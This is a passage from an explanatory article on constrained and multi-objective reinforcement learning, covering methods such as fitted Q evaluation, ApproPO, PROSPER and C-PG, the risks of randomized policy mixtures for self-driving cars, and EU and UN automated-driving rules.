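Suppose the initial guess for the braking cost is zero everywhere. After the first pass, the function assigns a cost of 1 to braking and 0 to every other action. The second pass adds any braking the new policy would do one step later, the third adds the step after that, and so on. The data only has to show what happens immediately after the recorded action, because the formula uses the new policy's choice of action at every later step. The training step (fitted Q iteration) works the same way, except that it uses the lowest-cost next action instead of the one the policy would choose.

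An older approach, importance weighting, reweights each recorded trip by how likely the new policy would have been to make the same choices. It fails on long trips with deterministic policies because a single different action gives a trip zero weight. Trips in the racing data lasted up to 469 steps, so the estimate was usually zero. Le and colleagues replaced the policy with a slightly random version, but the errors remained large. They also tested methods that rely on a learned model of the racing environment, which predicted poorly beyond a few steps. Fitted Q evaluation was clearly more accurate than any of these on the racing task, but only matched the best of them on a simple grid world.

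The method can't make up for missing data. The error bound assumes that the recordings cover the situations the new policy would encounter and that the network can represent the true costs. If the recordings contain no close passes of oncoming traffic, the regression can only extrapolate the costs of such passes from other situations. The price method also uses the same estimates to choose prices and to check that the mixture meets its limits. If the estimates understate how much a policy brakes, the policy will seem to meet the braking limit, and the price won't rise to correct it.

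### The car-racing experiment

Le and colleagues tested the Lagrangian method on a simulated racing track divided into 281 tiles. The driving policy receives only colour images of 96 by 96 pixels and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. It gains about 3.6 points for each new tile, loses 0.1 per time step, and has to cover more than 95% of the track.

The researchers trained a baseline agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no limits on how it drove. It was fast but jerky. They recorded about 1,500 trajectories, or around 94,000 transitions, from randomized runs of this agent, and the price method learned only from these. Braking and distance from the lane centre were each limited to 75% of the baseline's level, and the price budget was 10.

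In the first few rounds, the mixture exceeded the braking limit. After that it met both limits, with a main cost comparable to the unrestricted agent's. Its main cost and both limited costs were also clearly lower than those of the recorded driving. The paper plots these results but doesn't give exact figures.

For comparison, the researchers tried one-shot weighting, which trains a single policy for one fixed set of weights on the limits. They first ran an older algorithm, least-squares policy iteration, with the weights their own method had found. The resulting policies did well on the main objective but didn't satisfy the limits acceptably. The researchers then searched a grid of weights with both this algorithm and fitted Q iteration. About 10% of the policies from this search met both limits, and all of those came from fitted Q iteration. Small changes in the weights led to large changes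 in how the car drove. A grid search is still practical with two limits, but each added limit multiplies the number of combinations to try.

The experiment supports setting the weights automatically much more than it supports choosing among policies at random. If one weighting in ten produced a policy within both limits, a mixture wasn't necessary to meet them. The appendix also reports that the individual policies in the mixture almost always met the limits. So the algorithm had mainly found good weights, and most of the policies trained with them would have been acceptable on their own. A mixture makes a difference when there is a sharp either-or choice, as in the cyclist example, and the racing task doesn't seem to have one.

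Le and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want a random draw use the estimates from fitted Q evaluation, which they already have for every policy in the mixture, to pick the best single policy. In the racing task, that policy would probably have done almost as well as the mixture. But in the cyclist example, every policy in the mixture either breaks the limit or never overtakes.

### Any convex target set

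Penalty weights can enforce an upper limit on each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to any convex target set, including sets with curved boundaries. A designer could use such a set to require that the car divide its time among the lanes in roughly the same proportions as human drivers.

Their algorithm, ApproPO, needs three things: a standard training method, a way to estimate a policy's average measurements, and a way to find the point of the target set nearest to any given point. It starts from the fact that, for suitable target sets, the distance can be written as

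$$\operatorname{dist}(\bar z,\mathcal C)=\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\;\lambda\cdot\bar z,$$

where $\bar z$ is the vector of average measurements, $\mathcal C$ is the target set and $\Lambda$ contains the arrows, of length at most 1, that point away from the set. If the average is off target, the arrow that gives the maximum points from the set towards it.

In each round, the algorithm trains a policy with the reward $-\lambda\cdot z$, which pushes the measurements $z$ in the direction opposite to the current vector $\lambda$. It then estimates the new policy's average measurements and turns $\lambda$ towards them for the next round. The output is a mixture that picks one of the rounds' policies with equal probability and follows it for a whole trip.

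The distance formula applies directly only to cones, which are sets that stay the same when all their points are multiplied by the same positive number. To handle bounded sets, Miryoosefi and colleagues add a constant to the list of measurements, which turns the target set into a slice through a cone in a space with one more dimension.

After $T$ rounds, the mixture's distance from the target set exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most

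$$\Big(\frac{b}{1-\gamma}+\epsilon_1\Big)\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\epsilon_0+2\epsilon_1,$$

where $b$ bounds the measurements at each step, $\epsilon_0$ is how far the trained policies fall short of the best ones for their rewards, and $\epsilon_1$ is the error in the estimated measurements. More rounds shrink the first term but not the other two. If training keeps getting stuck on mediocre policies, the mixture may stay off target however long the algorithm runs.

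The formula is also pessimistic. With $b=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a total can be as large as 100, and getting the first term down to 1 takes 10,000 rounds, each with its own trained policy. To reduce the work, Miryoosefi and colleagues stop training a policy once it is good enough for the current arrow. They also store every policy and reuse one if it already does well for a new arrow, and they end the whole process when the running average is close to the target set.

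ApproPO looks for an acceptable policy and doesn't minimize a main criterion. A developer who wants the quickest acceptable car can still use it by checking whether an average of 12 minutes is achievable within the other limits, then 11 minutes, and so on. The stored policies remain useful throughout this search.

The researchers tested ApproPO on a small grid where a simulated Mars rover has to reach the opposite corner without hitting rocks. One move in 20 goes in a random direction. The rover had to keep its probability of hitting a rock to at most 0.2 and earn a reward of at least −0.17, slightly below the level that an existing penalty-based method had reached. In results averaged over 25 runs, ApproPO met both requirements after about 8,000 steps of experience, roughly as many as the older method needed to reach a similar result.

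They then required the rover to spread its visits almost evenly over one half of the grid, a requirement the older method can't handle. ApproPO met it as well. A mixture suits this requirement because the rover has to draw among several routes to visit all the squares evenly. But this grid problem, with policies of 8,704 parameters each, is much smaller than driving from camera images.

### Comparing language models on many criteria

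Most recent work on these ideas is about large language models. Their developers face a similar problem, since people want answers that are correct, complete, polite and in the requested format. Here the policy is the language model, and its action is a whole response to a prompt.

Several methods from 2025 combine criteria without simply adding them up. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses the distance from a target set, and *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri et al., 2025) puts limits on individual criteria. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Back to Blackwell* (2026) that neither method deals with cyclic preferences. They say that Xiong and Singh assume a consistent ranking on each criterion, and that Agnihotri and co-authors avoid cycles by comparing the model only with one fixed rival.

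Zhang and colleagues go back to the Blackwell winner and train a language model to approximate it, using an algorithm called PROSPER. Each prompt has a checklist of criteria, and a second language model, the judge, compares two responses on one criterion at a time. The judge isn't consistent either. In a test on 100 prompts, its preferences often formed cycles, though less often when it judged the criteria separately than when it gave one verdict on the whole checklist.

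The definition of the Blackwell winner requires the worst rival, and finding it would mean training a second language model against the first. Zhang and colleagues add that a completely free rival could make every policy look equally bad. They therefore penalize the rival for moving away from a reference model. For a single prompt, the goal becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{j}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\Big[P_j(\pi,\pi')+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],$$

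where $P_j(\pi,\pi')$ is the probability that the model $\pi$ beats the rival $\pi'$ on criterion $j$, KL measures how much the rival's response probabilities differ from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

With the penalty, there is a formula for the worst rival, so nobody has to train it:

$$\pi'(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{-P_j(\pi,y)/\beta}.$$

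The rival gives the same responses as the reference model, but favors those that tend to beat the current model. For example, the reference model might be equally likely to give two responses, one that the current model beats 30% of the time and another that it beats 70% of the time. The rival would then give the first about 55 times as often as the second with $\beta=0.1$, but only about 1.5 times as often with $\beta=1$.

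In each round, PROSPER samples a few responses to every prompt from both the current model and the reference model. The judge compares them on each checklist item, and the algorithm picks the item on which the current model does worst. It then adjusts the model by regression to make responses that do well on this item more likely. This is similar to the price method, which keeps raising the price of whatever is over its limit.

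PROSPER simplifies the original idea by using a target set with the same minimum for every criterion. A designer can't ask for 0.4 on one criterion and 0.2 on another, or let two criteria compensate for each other as in $S_2$. Because the minimum is at least half the votes, its exact level doesn't affect the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. They compared PROSPER with two reduced versions of itself and with a method that combines the checklist scores using weights that another language model generates for each prompt. The scores below come from Arena-Hard, which tests general chat, and AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following. A separate language model judges the answers in both.

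| | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 37.1 | 20.6 | 24.1 |
| Weighted checklist | 42.5 | 41.4 | 22.8 | 26.2 |
| PROSPER with one joint verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| PROSPER with a fixed rival | 47.6 | 51.2 | 25.1 | 34.8 |
| Full PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 26.0 | 35.8 |

The full version has the highest score in every column, but the benefit of keeping the criteria separate varies a lot. On AlpacaEval, it adds 11 points for the smaller model and practically nothing for the larger one. When the scoring corrects for answer length, the larger model does slightly better with the joint verdict (38.2 against 37.6). Adapting the rival adds about 1 point or slightly more in three of the four columns, and 4 points in the other. Without error margins, it is hard to tell whether the smaller differences are real.

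The gain over the weighted checklist is larger, but the two methods differ in how they judge responses as well as in how they combine criteria. PROSPER's judge compares two responses, while the other method's judge scores each response separately. The judge used to train PROSPER also preferred PROSPER's responses to the original model's about three quarters of the time, and to the weighted method's about two thirds. On five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, the average score fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.7 for the larger model and from 65.6 to 64.7 for the smaller.

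### What neural networks do to the guarantees

Zhang and colleagues assume that the set of available policies is convex, meaning that for any two policies, the set also contains one that gives each response the average of their probabilities. The set of networks of a fixed size generally isn't convex. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't solve this, because the resulting network may behave like neither.

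The price method and ApproPO avoid this problem by keeping all the trained networks and choosing among them at random. PROSPER produces a single network. Under its theorem, at least one of the models from the training rounds is close to the best, but the theorem doesn't identify which one. The proof bounds the models' average shortfall over all rounds. Because the objective is concave, an equal mixture of the models would do at least as well as they do on average, so the mixture would have a guarantee that the final model lacks. The theorem assumes that each regression fits almost perfectly, which the researchers consider reasonable for modern networks but don't prove.

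Using a single network restricts a language model less than it restricts a driving policy. A language model normally draws its response at random, so one network can give a cautious answer 30% of the time and a bold one 70% of the time. The driving policies described earlier output one trajectory for each situation, so developers who want a 30–70 mixture have to keep two policies or train a network that outputs probabilities.

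PROSPER's results are no evidence that the same approach would work for a car. The judge can read the whole response to a prompt before evaluating it. The training also treats each prompt separately, so a bad answer doesn't make the next prompt harder. In traffic, each action changes what the car faces next, and the worst outcomes are so rare that a few sampled drives will usually contain none. PROSPER estimates how the model compares with its rival using two sampled responses from each. Two drives by each policy would show which was smoother, but hardly ever which was more likely to crash.

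## Deciding what may be left to chance

Suppose one policy takes 20 minutes on a route and brakes hard twice, while another takes 30 minutes and never brakes hard. The designer wants trips of at most 25 minutes with at most one hard brake. A car that picks one of the two policies for each trip, with equal probability, averages 25 minutes and one hard brake. It meets both limits on average, but every trip breaks one of them by either braking hard too often or taking too long.

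### Average limits and per-trip limits

An average limit applies to the expected value over many trips, while a per-trip limit applies to every trip separately. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, defines both, along with an "anytime" limit that applies at every moment of a trip. If step $h$ has cost $c_h$ and the budget is $B$, the three are

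$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h c_h\Big]\le B,\qquad \max_{\tau}\sum_h c_h\le B,\qquad \max_{\tau}\,\max_t\sum_{h\le t}c_h\le B,$$

where $\tau$ stands for any trip that could happen. The anytime limit is stricter than the per-trip limit only if some steps lower the total. For example, a car with a 50-litre tank might need 60 litres to reach a pump, where it would take on 20. Its total for the trip is 40 litres, which is within the limit, but it runs dry on the way.

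Limits on averages suit quantities that add up for the same person or company. A taxi company pays for the total wear on its brakes, so a gentle trip makes up for a rough one. But a passenger who misses a train isn't helped by someone else arriving early.

The same distinction matters when designers rate trips. Suppose a rider gives 6 out of 10 to the fast, rough trip and 6 to the slow, smooth one, but would give 9 to a 25-minute trip with one hard brake. If the designer rates the mixture by its average outcome, it gets a 9. But nobody ever takes that trip, and the average of the ratings that riders actually give is 6. In general, if $V_i$ is the average rating of the trips that policy $i$ produces and $q_i$ is the probability of drawing it, the mixture's average rating is

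$$\sum_i q_i V_i\le\max_i V_i.$$

Choosing at random among several policies can help if the designer scores the average outcome. If the designer instead scores each outcome and then averages the scores, the best single policy is always at least as good as any random mix.

Now suppose the car draws a policy at random for each half of the route, and the fast policy brakes hard once in each half. Half of all trips then combine a fast half with a slow one and meet both limits. But a car that always drove the first half fast and the second half slowly would meet both limits every time. Random draws within a trip can do better than each base policy, but no better than the best fixed schedule for switching between them.

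More draws don't necessarily help either. A journey of ten such routes, with one draw per route, has ten times the limits (250 minutes and ten hard brakes). The car meets both only if it draws each policy exactly five times, which happens on 25% of journeys. If the designer relaxes the limits to 260 minutes and 12 hard brakes, the share rises to 66%. Frequent draws bring each journey closer to the average, but this helps only if the average is comfortably within the limits.

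### What averaging does to collision risk

If the car picks one policy at random for each trip, its expected collision rate is a weighted average of the base policies' rates, so it can't be lower than that of the safest base policy. A mixture can be quicker or smoother than the safest policy, but not safer.

An average limit on risk can also hide a dangerous policy. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), suggest an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours. Suppose one policy causes 0.5 fatalities in ten million hours and another causes 3. A car that uses the second policy for 20% of its hours has a rate of

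$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times3=1,$$

which just meets the figure. Its passengers and everyone around it spend a fifth of the time exposed to a policy three times over the limit, and the car is twice as dangerous overall as it would be with the safer policy alone.

Policies with small probabilities are even harder to notice. R2, the mixture computed for the second target set in the driving study, gives Policy A a probability of 1%. A policy with that share would be in control for 100,000 of every ten million hours driven. If it caused ten fatalities per ten million hours of its own driving, it would cause only 0.1 on average in that time, so accident records would probably include no deaths caused by it.

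No policy that lets the car drive can guarantee that nobody will ever run into it, so a per-trip limit is unsuitable for collisions. Designers can instead set a maximum expected collision rate for each policy separately, and reserve per-trip limits for things the car controls, such as the minimum time to collision it requires before entering the oncoming lane.

### Limits that hold from every point of the trip

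A third option lies between an average limit and a per-trip limit. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) introduce it in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* with the example of a robot that must cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks cause 10 units of wheel damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected damage must stay below 5, although the simplified version that they analyse also allows exactly 5.

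The robot gets a look at tunnel A before it commits, and what it sees is correct 80% of the time. If it sees rocks, the expected damage in A rises to 8, and if it sees none, the expected damage falls to 2. Both sightings are equally likely, so always taking A has an expected cost of

$$0.5\times8+0.5\times2=5,$$

which is within the limit. It also has the highest expected reward, 12 against 10 for choosing B at the start. The optimal policy therefore enters tunnel A even after seeing rocks, although the expected damage is now well over the limit and a safe tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

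The policy is also inconsistent if the robot replans, because a planner that applied the same limit after the robot had seen rocks would choose B. According to the researchers, a robot that heads for A and then switches to B does worse than one that chose B from the start. This matters for cars because driving systems usually replan after every new observation.

Forbidding randomness doesn't solve the problem. The robot's policy is already deterministic, and the good luck of seeing no rocks in some runs pays for the damage in others. Ho and colleagues instead apply the limit again at every point of the run:

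$$W(h_t)+\gamma^t\,V_C^{\pi}(b_t)\le\hat c.$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the robot has done and observed by step $t$, $W$ is the expected cost so far, and $V_C^{\pi}(b_t)$ is the expected cost of continuing with policy $\pi$, given what the robot now believes. The factor $\gamma^t$ discounts later costs, and $\hat c$ is the limit. After the robot sees rocks, the left side is 8 for tunnel A, so it has to take B. If it sees no rocks, it may enter A, even though it could still hit some. The rule allows for bad luck that the robot couldn't foresee, but not for choosing an excessive risk because it might have been luckier.

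The researchers prove that if any policy satisfies this rule, some deterministic policy is optimal. Suppose the optimal policy chooses at random between two actions at some point. The limit applies after either action, so each has to satisfy it on its own. The designer can therefore always choose the better of the two and lose nothing. Randomness was useful under average limits because an action below the limit could offset one above it, which this rule doesn't allow.

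The same reasoning applies to a mixture of driving policies if the random draw of a policy counts as part of what has already happened. Once the car has drawn a policy, the expected cost of continuing with it must be within the limit. Every policy in the mixture therefore has to meet the limit on its own.

Under an average limit of 2 seconds in the oncoming lane, the car behind the cyclist could make its 5-second pass 40% of the time. If the 2-second limit applies from every point onward, the car may never overtake, and the delay goes back to 18 seconds. A designer who thinks a 5-second pass is safe in some conditions should set the limit at 5 seconds for those conditions. If a 5-second pass is too dangerous, making it only 40% of the time doesn't make any of those passes safer.

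### A safety floor for every policy

For driving, this suggests that developers should first set a minimum safety standard that every base policy has to meet by itself. They should repair or discard any policy that fails before computing a mixture of the rest to balance criteria such as comfort and speed.

In the driving study, a floor would probably have excluded Policy D, which steers towards obstacles by design. Policy D has a probability of 15% in R1, the mixture for the first target set, and 2% in R2, although neither target set requires it. But the floor couldn't have been based on the study's collision-risk scores, because they only reflect viewers' impressions.

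In other cases, the floor may remove the only policy that is quick enough, so no mixture of the remaining policies will meet the speed target. The designer then has to accept a slower car or train a better policy.

Testing each policy separately is enough if the car draws one policy per trip. If it switches policies during a trip, the developers also have to test the switches. A policy that always stays behind cyclists may be safe in the situations it normally gets into, but those never include the middle of an overtaking manoeuvre. If the car draws that policy while it is alongside the bicycle in the oncoming lane, the separate tests don't cover what happens next. The car should therefore switch only in situations from which every policy in the mixture meets the floor.

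### When to draw

A car can draw a policy once per trip, after each stretch of road or at every action. Bhatia and colleagues had it draw every 18 time steps, while each policy planned 6 steps ahead. Plans made in the last five steps before a draw therefore included steps that another policy might carry out.

The published probabilities show what the choice of interval does. The table gives separate calculations for the study's 80-step runs, assuming that every draw is independent:

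| Timing of draws | Average changes of policy, R1 | Average changes of policy, R2 | Runs that include Policy D, R1 | Runs that include Policy D, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per run | 0 | 0 | 15% | 2% |
| Every 18 steps | 3.0 | 1.9 | 56% | 10% |
| Every step | 60 | 38 | almost 100% | 80% |

Drawing more often spreads Policy D's time in control over many more trips without changing its average share, so more passengers get a short stretch of it and fewer get a whole trip. This may be fairer if the policy is mildly unpleasant, but it is no improvement if the policy is dangerous.

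Each change of policy can also produce a jolt. Suppose one policy is accelerating the car at 1 m/s² when the car draws another that brakes at 2 m/s². For vehicles that carry standing or unrestrained passengers, European Commission rules cap the rate of change of acceleration at 5 m/s³ in ordinary driving where no specific traffic rule applies. At that rate, the change from accelerating to braking takes 0.6 seconds. If the car draws ten times per second and follows each new policy at once, the change takes a tenth of a second, at 30 m/s³. A controller could smooth the change, but the car would then spend much of its time driving in a way that none of its policies prescribes.

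Other road users mostly care whether the car will finish a manoeuvre it has started. A car that draws its policy once per trip behaves consistently throughout an encounter, although the next car of the same model may behave differently. If the car draws again during the trip, it may signal that it is about to pull out and then draw a policy that stays in its lane. The same EU rules require automated vehicles to interact safely with other road users, for example by signalling manoeuvres, and signals are of little use if a later draw can cancel the manoeuvre.

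Drawing a policy at random for every action also undermines the averaging that the mixture relies on. Suppose overtaking the cyclist takes five one-second actions and the car chooses "overtake" with a probability of 40% each second. The chance of choosing it five times in a row is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The car would keep pulling out and dropping back instead of completing 40% of its passes. Its average delay and time in the oncoming lane would not match the weighted averages of the two base policies.

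Choosing individual actions at random can work if the probabilities depend on the situation. For example, the car could decide to start a pass with a probability of 40%, but always finish a pass it has begun. The theory of constrained Markov decision processes uses this kind of randomness.

Drawing once per trip is best if the developers want the mixture's average costs to match their calculations exactly, but it also produces the largest differences between trips. In the opening example, the standard deviation of travel time is 5 minutes with one draw and about 3.5 minutes with a separate draw for each half of the trip. If people want each ride to contain some of both styles, the car has to switch during the trip, preferably at natural breaks such as a stop at a traffic light.

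### The case against randomness

Limits on averages usually produce policies that choose some actions at random. McMahan objects to such policies and asks readers to "imagine a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes". He argues that deterministic policies are predictable, easier to implement and better for coordinating several vehicles.

The objection is strongest against a car that draws at random for every action. It is weaker against a car that draws once per trip, since nobody on the road can tell that car from one with a single fixed policy. A deterministic policy can also be unpredictable, because people see only the car's behaviour, and a network that reacts to tiny differences in its camera images can look just as erratic.

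Accountability is a more serious problem. The European Commission rules require automated vehicles to record certain events, including the start of a lane change in the 30 seconds before a detected collision, together with the reason for the event "as appropriate". If a car changed lanes because of a random draw, the recorded reason would have to be a random number. Developers can store that number to make the draw reproducible, so investigators could find out exactly what the car did, but this wouldn't explain why changing lanes was sensible.

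### What it costs to exclude randomness

Excluding randomness can make the car's performance worse. In the earlier example, where half of the passes take 3 seconds in the oncoming lane and half take 7, the best deterministic policy overtakes only when the pass takes 3 seconds. Its average delay is 9 seconds, compared with 7.7 when the car may randomize.

The difference shrinks as the car learns to distinguish more kinds of encounter. If there were 100 equally common kinds, the car would need to randomize in only one of them, and never overtaking in that one would add less than 0.18 seconds to the average delay. If encounters varied continuously, the car would not need to randomize at all.

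Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard under average limits, as described earlier, and McMahan points out that it is also NP-hard under per-trip limits, anytime limits, and chance limits (which restrict the probability of a bad event). With two or more average, per-trip or anytime limits, or a single chance limit, even finding a deterministic policy that meets the limits is NP-hard.

McMahan's main result is an algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best deterministic policy in polynomial time, which means that the time grows with some fixed power of the problem's size and the required accuracy. It turns the problem around. Instead of maximizing reward within a cost limit, it minimizes cost while achieving a required reward. At each step, it chooses an action and assigns each possible next state $s'$ a required reward $v_{s'}$, such that

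$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ge v,$$

where $v$ is the reward required from the current state $s$, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next states.

Suppose the reward is time saved and the car has to save 9 seconds per encounter on average. The algorithm can require it to save 18 seconds in the short encounters and none in the long ones, which uses an average of 1.5 seconds in the oncoming lane. Requiring the 18 seconds in the long encounters instead would use 3.5. Once the algorithm has assigned the requirements, it can solve each kind of encounter separately. Choosing among the huge number of possible assignments is hard, and resembles packing a knapsack with the most valuable items under a weight limit. McMahan's algorithm rounds the required rewards to a manageable number of values. Because it rounds rewards and not costs,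 the resulting policy still respects the cost limit.

The guarantee has conditions that make it hard to use for driving. The numbers of states, actions and steps must be finite, and the algorithm must be able to build up the cost step by step and state by state. Average, per-trip and anytime limits qualify, but chance limits don't. The method also doesn't cover combinations of these limits, such as separate limits on a car's braking, travel time and lane position. McMahan says such problems are provably impossible to approximate efficiently.

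Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, take a different approach, which handles several limits on averages as well as continuous states and actions. Their algorithm, C-PG, adds random noise during training so that the policy tries different behaviour and learns from the results, then switches the noise off for the finished car. Developers can add the noise to the actions, for instance by steering slightly more or less than the network's output, or to the network's parameters, so that the car tries slightly different versions of the policy.

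Like the price method described earlier, C-PG puts a price on each limited cost. For a given policy, its ideal price is

$$\lambda_i=\frac1\omega\,\max(0,\;J_i-b_i),$$

where $J_i$ is the expected cost, $b_i$ is its limit and $\omega$ is a small positive number. The price is zero within the limit and rises with the excess, which prevents the endless swings between prices that made a mixture necessary in the cyclist example. Under the paper's assumptions, the final policy itself approaches the best one, so developers don't have to keep the policies from earlier rounds.

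But the formula means that a limit has a positive multiplier only if the policy slightly exceeds it. If a limit needs a multiplier of 3.6 to have the right effect and $\omega$ is 0.1, the excess is 0.36. Developers can reduce the excess by choosing a smaller $\omega$, or compensate for it by setting the limit a little lower than they need.

Montenegro and colleagues also criticize the earlier method of Rozada and colleagues, which trains a deterministic policy without adding noise. The policy must rely on chance events in the environment to reach new situations, and these may be too rare. The number of samples in the method's guarantee grows as $1/\epsilon^{18}$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, so halving the error multiplies that number by about 262,000. Montenegro and colleagues add that the method handles only one limit, although Rozada and colleagues say their results extend to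 several.

C-PG's own guarantee depends on an assumption called gradient domination, which is roughly that a policy is already close to the best if no small change improves it much. This may hold for adjusting a following distance, but overtaking is again a problem, because moving slightly towards the oncoming lane is worse than staying behind, even when a complete pass would be better. Montenegro and colleagues got good results with the method on control tasks, but these don't show that it can handle such either-or decisions in traffic.

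### Chance and fairness among road users

Besides helping a policy meet limits, randomness has a moral argument in its favour, which is fairness. Suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist and an oncoming motorcyclist, and any extra room it gives one it takes from the other. If the total risk is the same either way, a policy that always favours the motorcyclist puts all the extra risk on cyclists. A random choice with equal probabilities gives both the same chance of being safe.

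Philosophers call this equality *ex ante*, or beforehand. Supporters of lotteries argue that when two people have equally strong claims and only one can benefit, giving them equal chances is fairest. In driving, a lottery also has the advantage that it can't depend on who the people are. A trained network might, for example, consistently give more room to people in bright clothing without anyone intending it.

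Critics judge the lottery *ex post*, after the outcome is known. If there is an accident, one person is hurt and the other isn't, just as with a fixed policy. The lottery changes who is likely to suffer but doesn't reduce the harm. The injured cyclist may also feel entitled to a better explanation than having lost a lottery. A supporter could reply that equal treatment beforehand is a better explanation than a policy of always favouring motorcyclists.

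The argument becomes harder if the risks differ. Suppose favouring the motorcyclist causes two injuries in a million passes and favouring the cyclist causes one. An equal lottery causes 1.5 on average, half an injury more than always favouring the cyclist. Someone who cares only about total harm would never accept this increase, while someone who cares about fairness might accept a small increase but presumably not a large one. They therefore disagree about how much extra harm is acceptable for the sake of equal chances.

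Most driving mixtures don't distribute risk between people with equal claims. When a car overtakes the cyclist 40% of the time, the passengers save time, while the cyclist and oncoming drivers share the risk without any benefit. The random draw gives each cyclist the same chance of being overtaken, but it doesn't make the arrangement fair between cyclists and passengers. To justify the mixture, the designer has to show that the risk is acceptable each time the car overtakes, which again requires a safety floor.

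The European Commission's rules address part of this question. If a car cannot avoid risking human life and can only choose whom to endanger, it may not weight people by personal characteristics. The car also may not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than those of its passengers, and its strategy for avoiding collisions should consider how vulnerable the people involved are. An equal lottery seems compatible with the ban on weighting, but so does minimizing total harm. A lottery that favors passengers would probably violate the rule on people outside the car. The provision on vulnerability is also a reason not to give a cyclist the same odds as someone protected by a car body.

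### What the driving rules require

The EU rules contain both kinds of limit. Their general standard is the absence of "unreasonable risk", which the European Commission defines as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This standard concerns average risk, as does the indicative fatality rate. Manufacturers may use other measures if they show that these also lead to an acceptable level of safety.

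Other provisions apply to individual events. The car has to obey traffic rules and avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, so a car that ignores a red light on every hundredth trip doesn't comply, even if its average is good. When the car has to stop because of a fault or because it is leaving the conditions it was designed for, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure.

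These are the provisions as adopted in 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the rules. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment took effect on 24 March 2026, added provisions for automated valet parking and removed limits on how many vehicles can get approval.

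In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted global rules for self-driving cars, with the same requirements under two international agreements. An official expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The rules won't automatically become law everywhere. Each country in the agreement covering the United States is expected to start its own process for incorporating them, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

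The UN standard is less specific about numbers. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's summary, says that an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. It must also obey traffic rules and avoid collisions in normal traffic, in critical situations and after failures. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's account of the January draft, stresses that there is no single numerical test. Instead, manufacturers submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

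It isn't clear whether the comparison with a careful driver applies to a mixture as a whole or to each policy in it. A proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a mixture is safe enough on average even though one of its policies isn't. This argument is weak because of the duties to obey traffic rules and avoid collisions, and because people don't normally call someone a careful driver if they drive carelessly on one trip in five.

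Random draws also make official tests less informative. The EU rules allow approval authorities to check any of the technical requirements with their own tests. Suppose an authority tests a car ten times and the car draws one policy per test. A policy with a probability of 15% would be missed in 20% of such test series, and one with a probability of 2% would be missed in 82% of them. The authority would need 149 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the 2% policy at least once. Requiring manufacturers to make each base policy available for separate testing would be much more efficient.

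## Letting the rider or the situation decide instead of chance

A mixture picks a policy without regard to who is in the car or why they are travelling. If a rider in a hurry draws the slow policy and a carsick rider draws the fast one, both get a bad ride that swapping the policies would have avoided. Developers can instead let the rider, the taxi company, or a rule that depends on the traffic make the choice. This requires either several policies or one policy with an adjustable style.

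### What a 60% majority can mean

In the opening example of Bhatia and colleagues, 60% of people prefer the comfort policy to the speed policy. This could mean that 60% of people always prefer comfort and 40% always prefer speed, or that everyone prefers comfort on 60% of occasions and speed on the rest. If people choose a style once and keep it, those with fixed tastes get the ride they want every time. People with changing tastes would all pick comfort and get the ride they want on 60% of occasions, which is no better than if the company had chosen comfort for them.

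Developers can check whether each person's taste is closer to fixed or random by asking the same people again. Someone with a fixed taste gives the same answer twice, while people whose taste changes at random agree with their earlier answer only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). The driving study asked each participant about each pair of policies only once, so its percentages don't show how much of the disagreement was between people.

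One person's answers may change because they want different things on different trips. Someone who wants speed on the way to work and comfort on the way home can choose a driving style before each trip. But a rider may also want to arrive as early as possible and never feel the brakes on the same trip. If no policy does both, the rider still has to give up one of these wishes, though a choice of styles lets them decide which.

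Some disagreements are about facts rather than taste. The few people in the driving study who expected Policy C to arrive before Policy B were probably mistaken, and no personal setting would make C faster than B.

For riders who really do differ, there is a simple argument for letting them choose. Let $f_r$ be the share of riders of type $r$ and $V_r(i)$ the average rating that they give to trips with policy $i$. Then

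$$\sum_r f_r\max_i V_r(i)\;\ge\;\max_i\sum_r f_rV_r(i).$$

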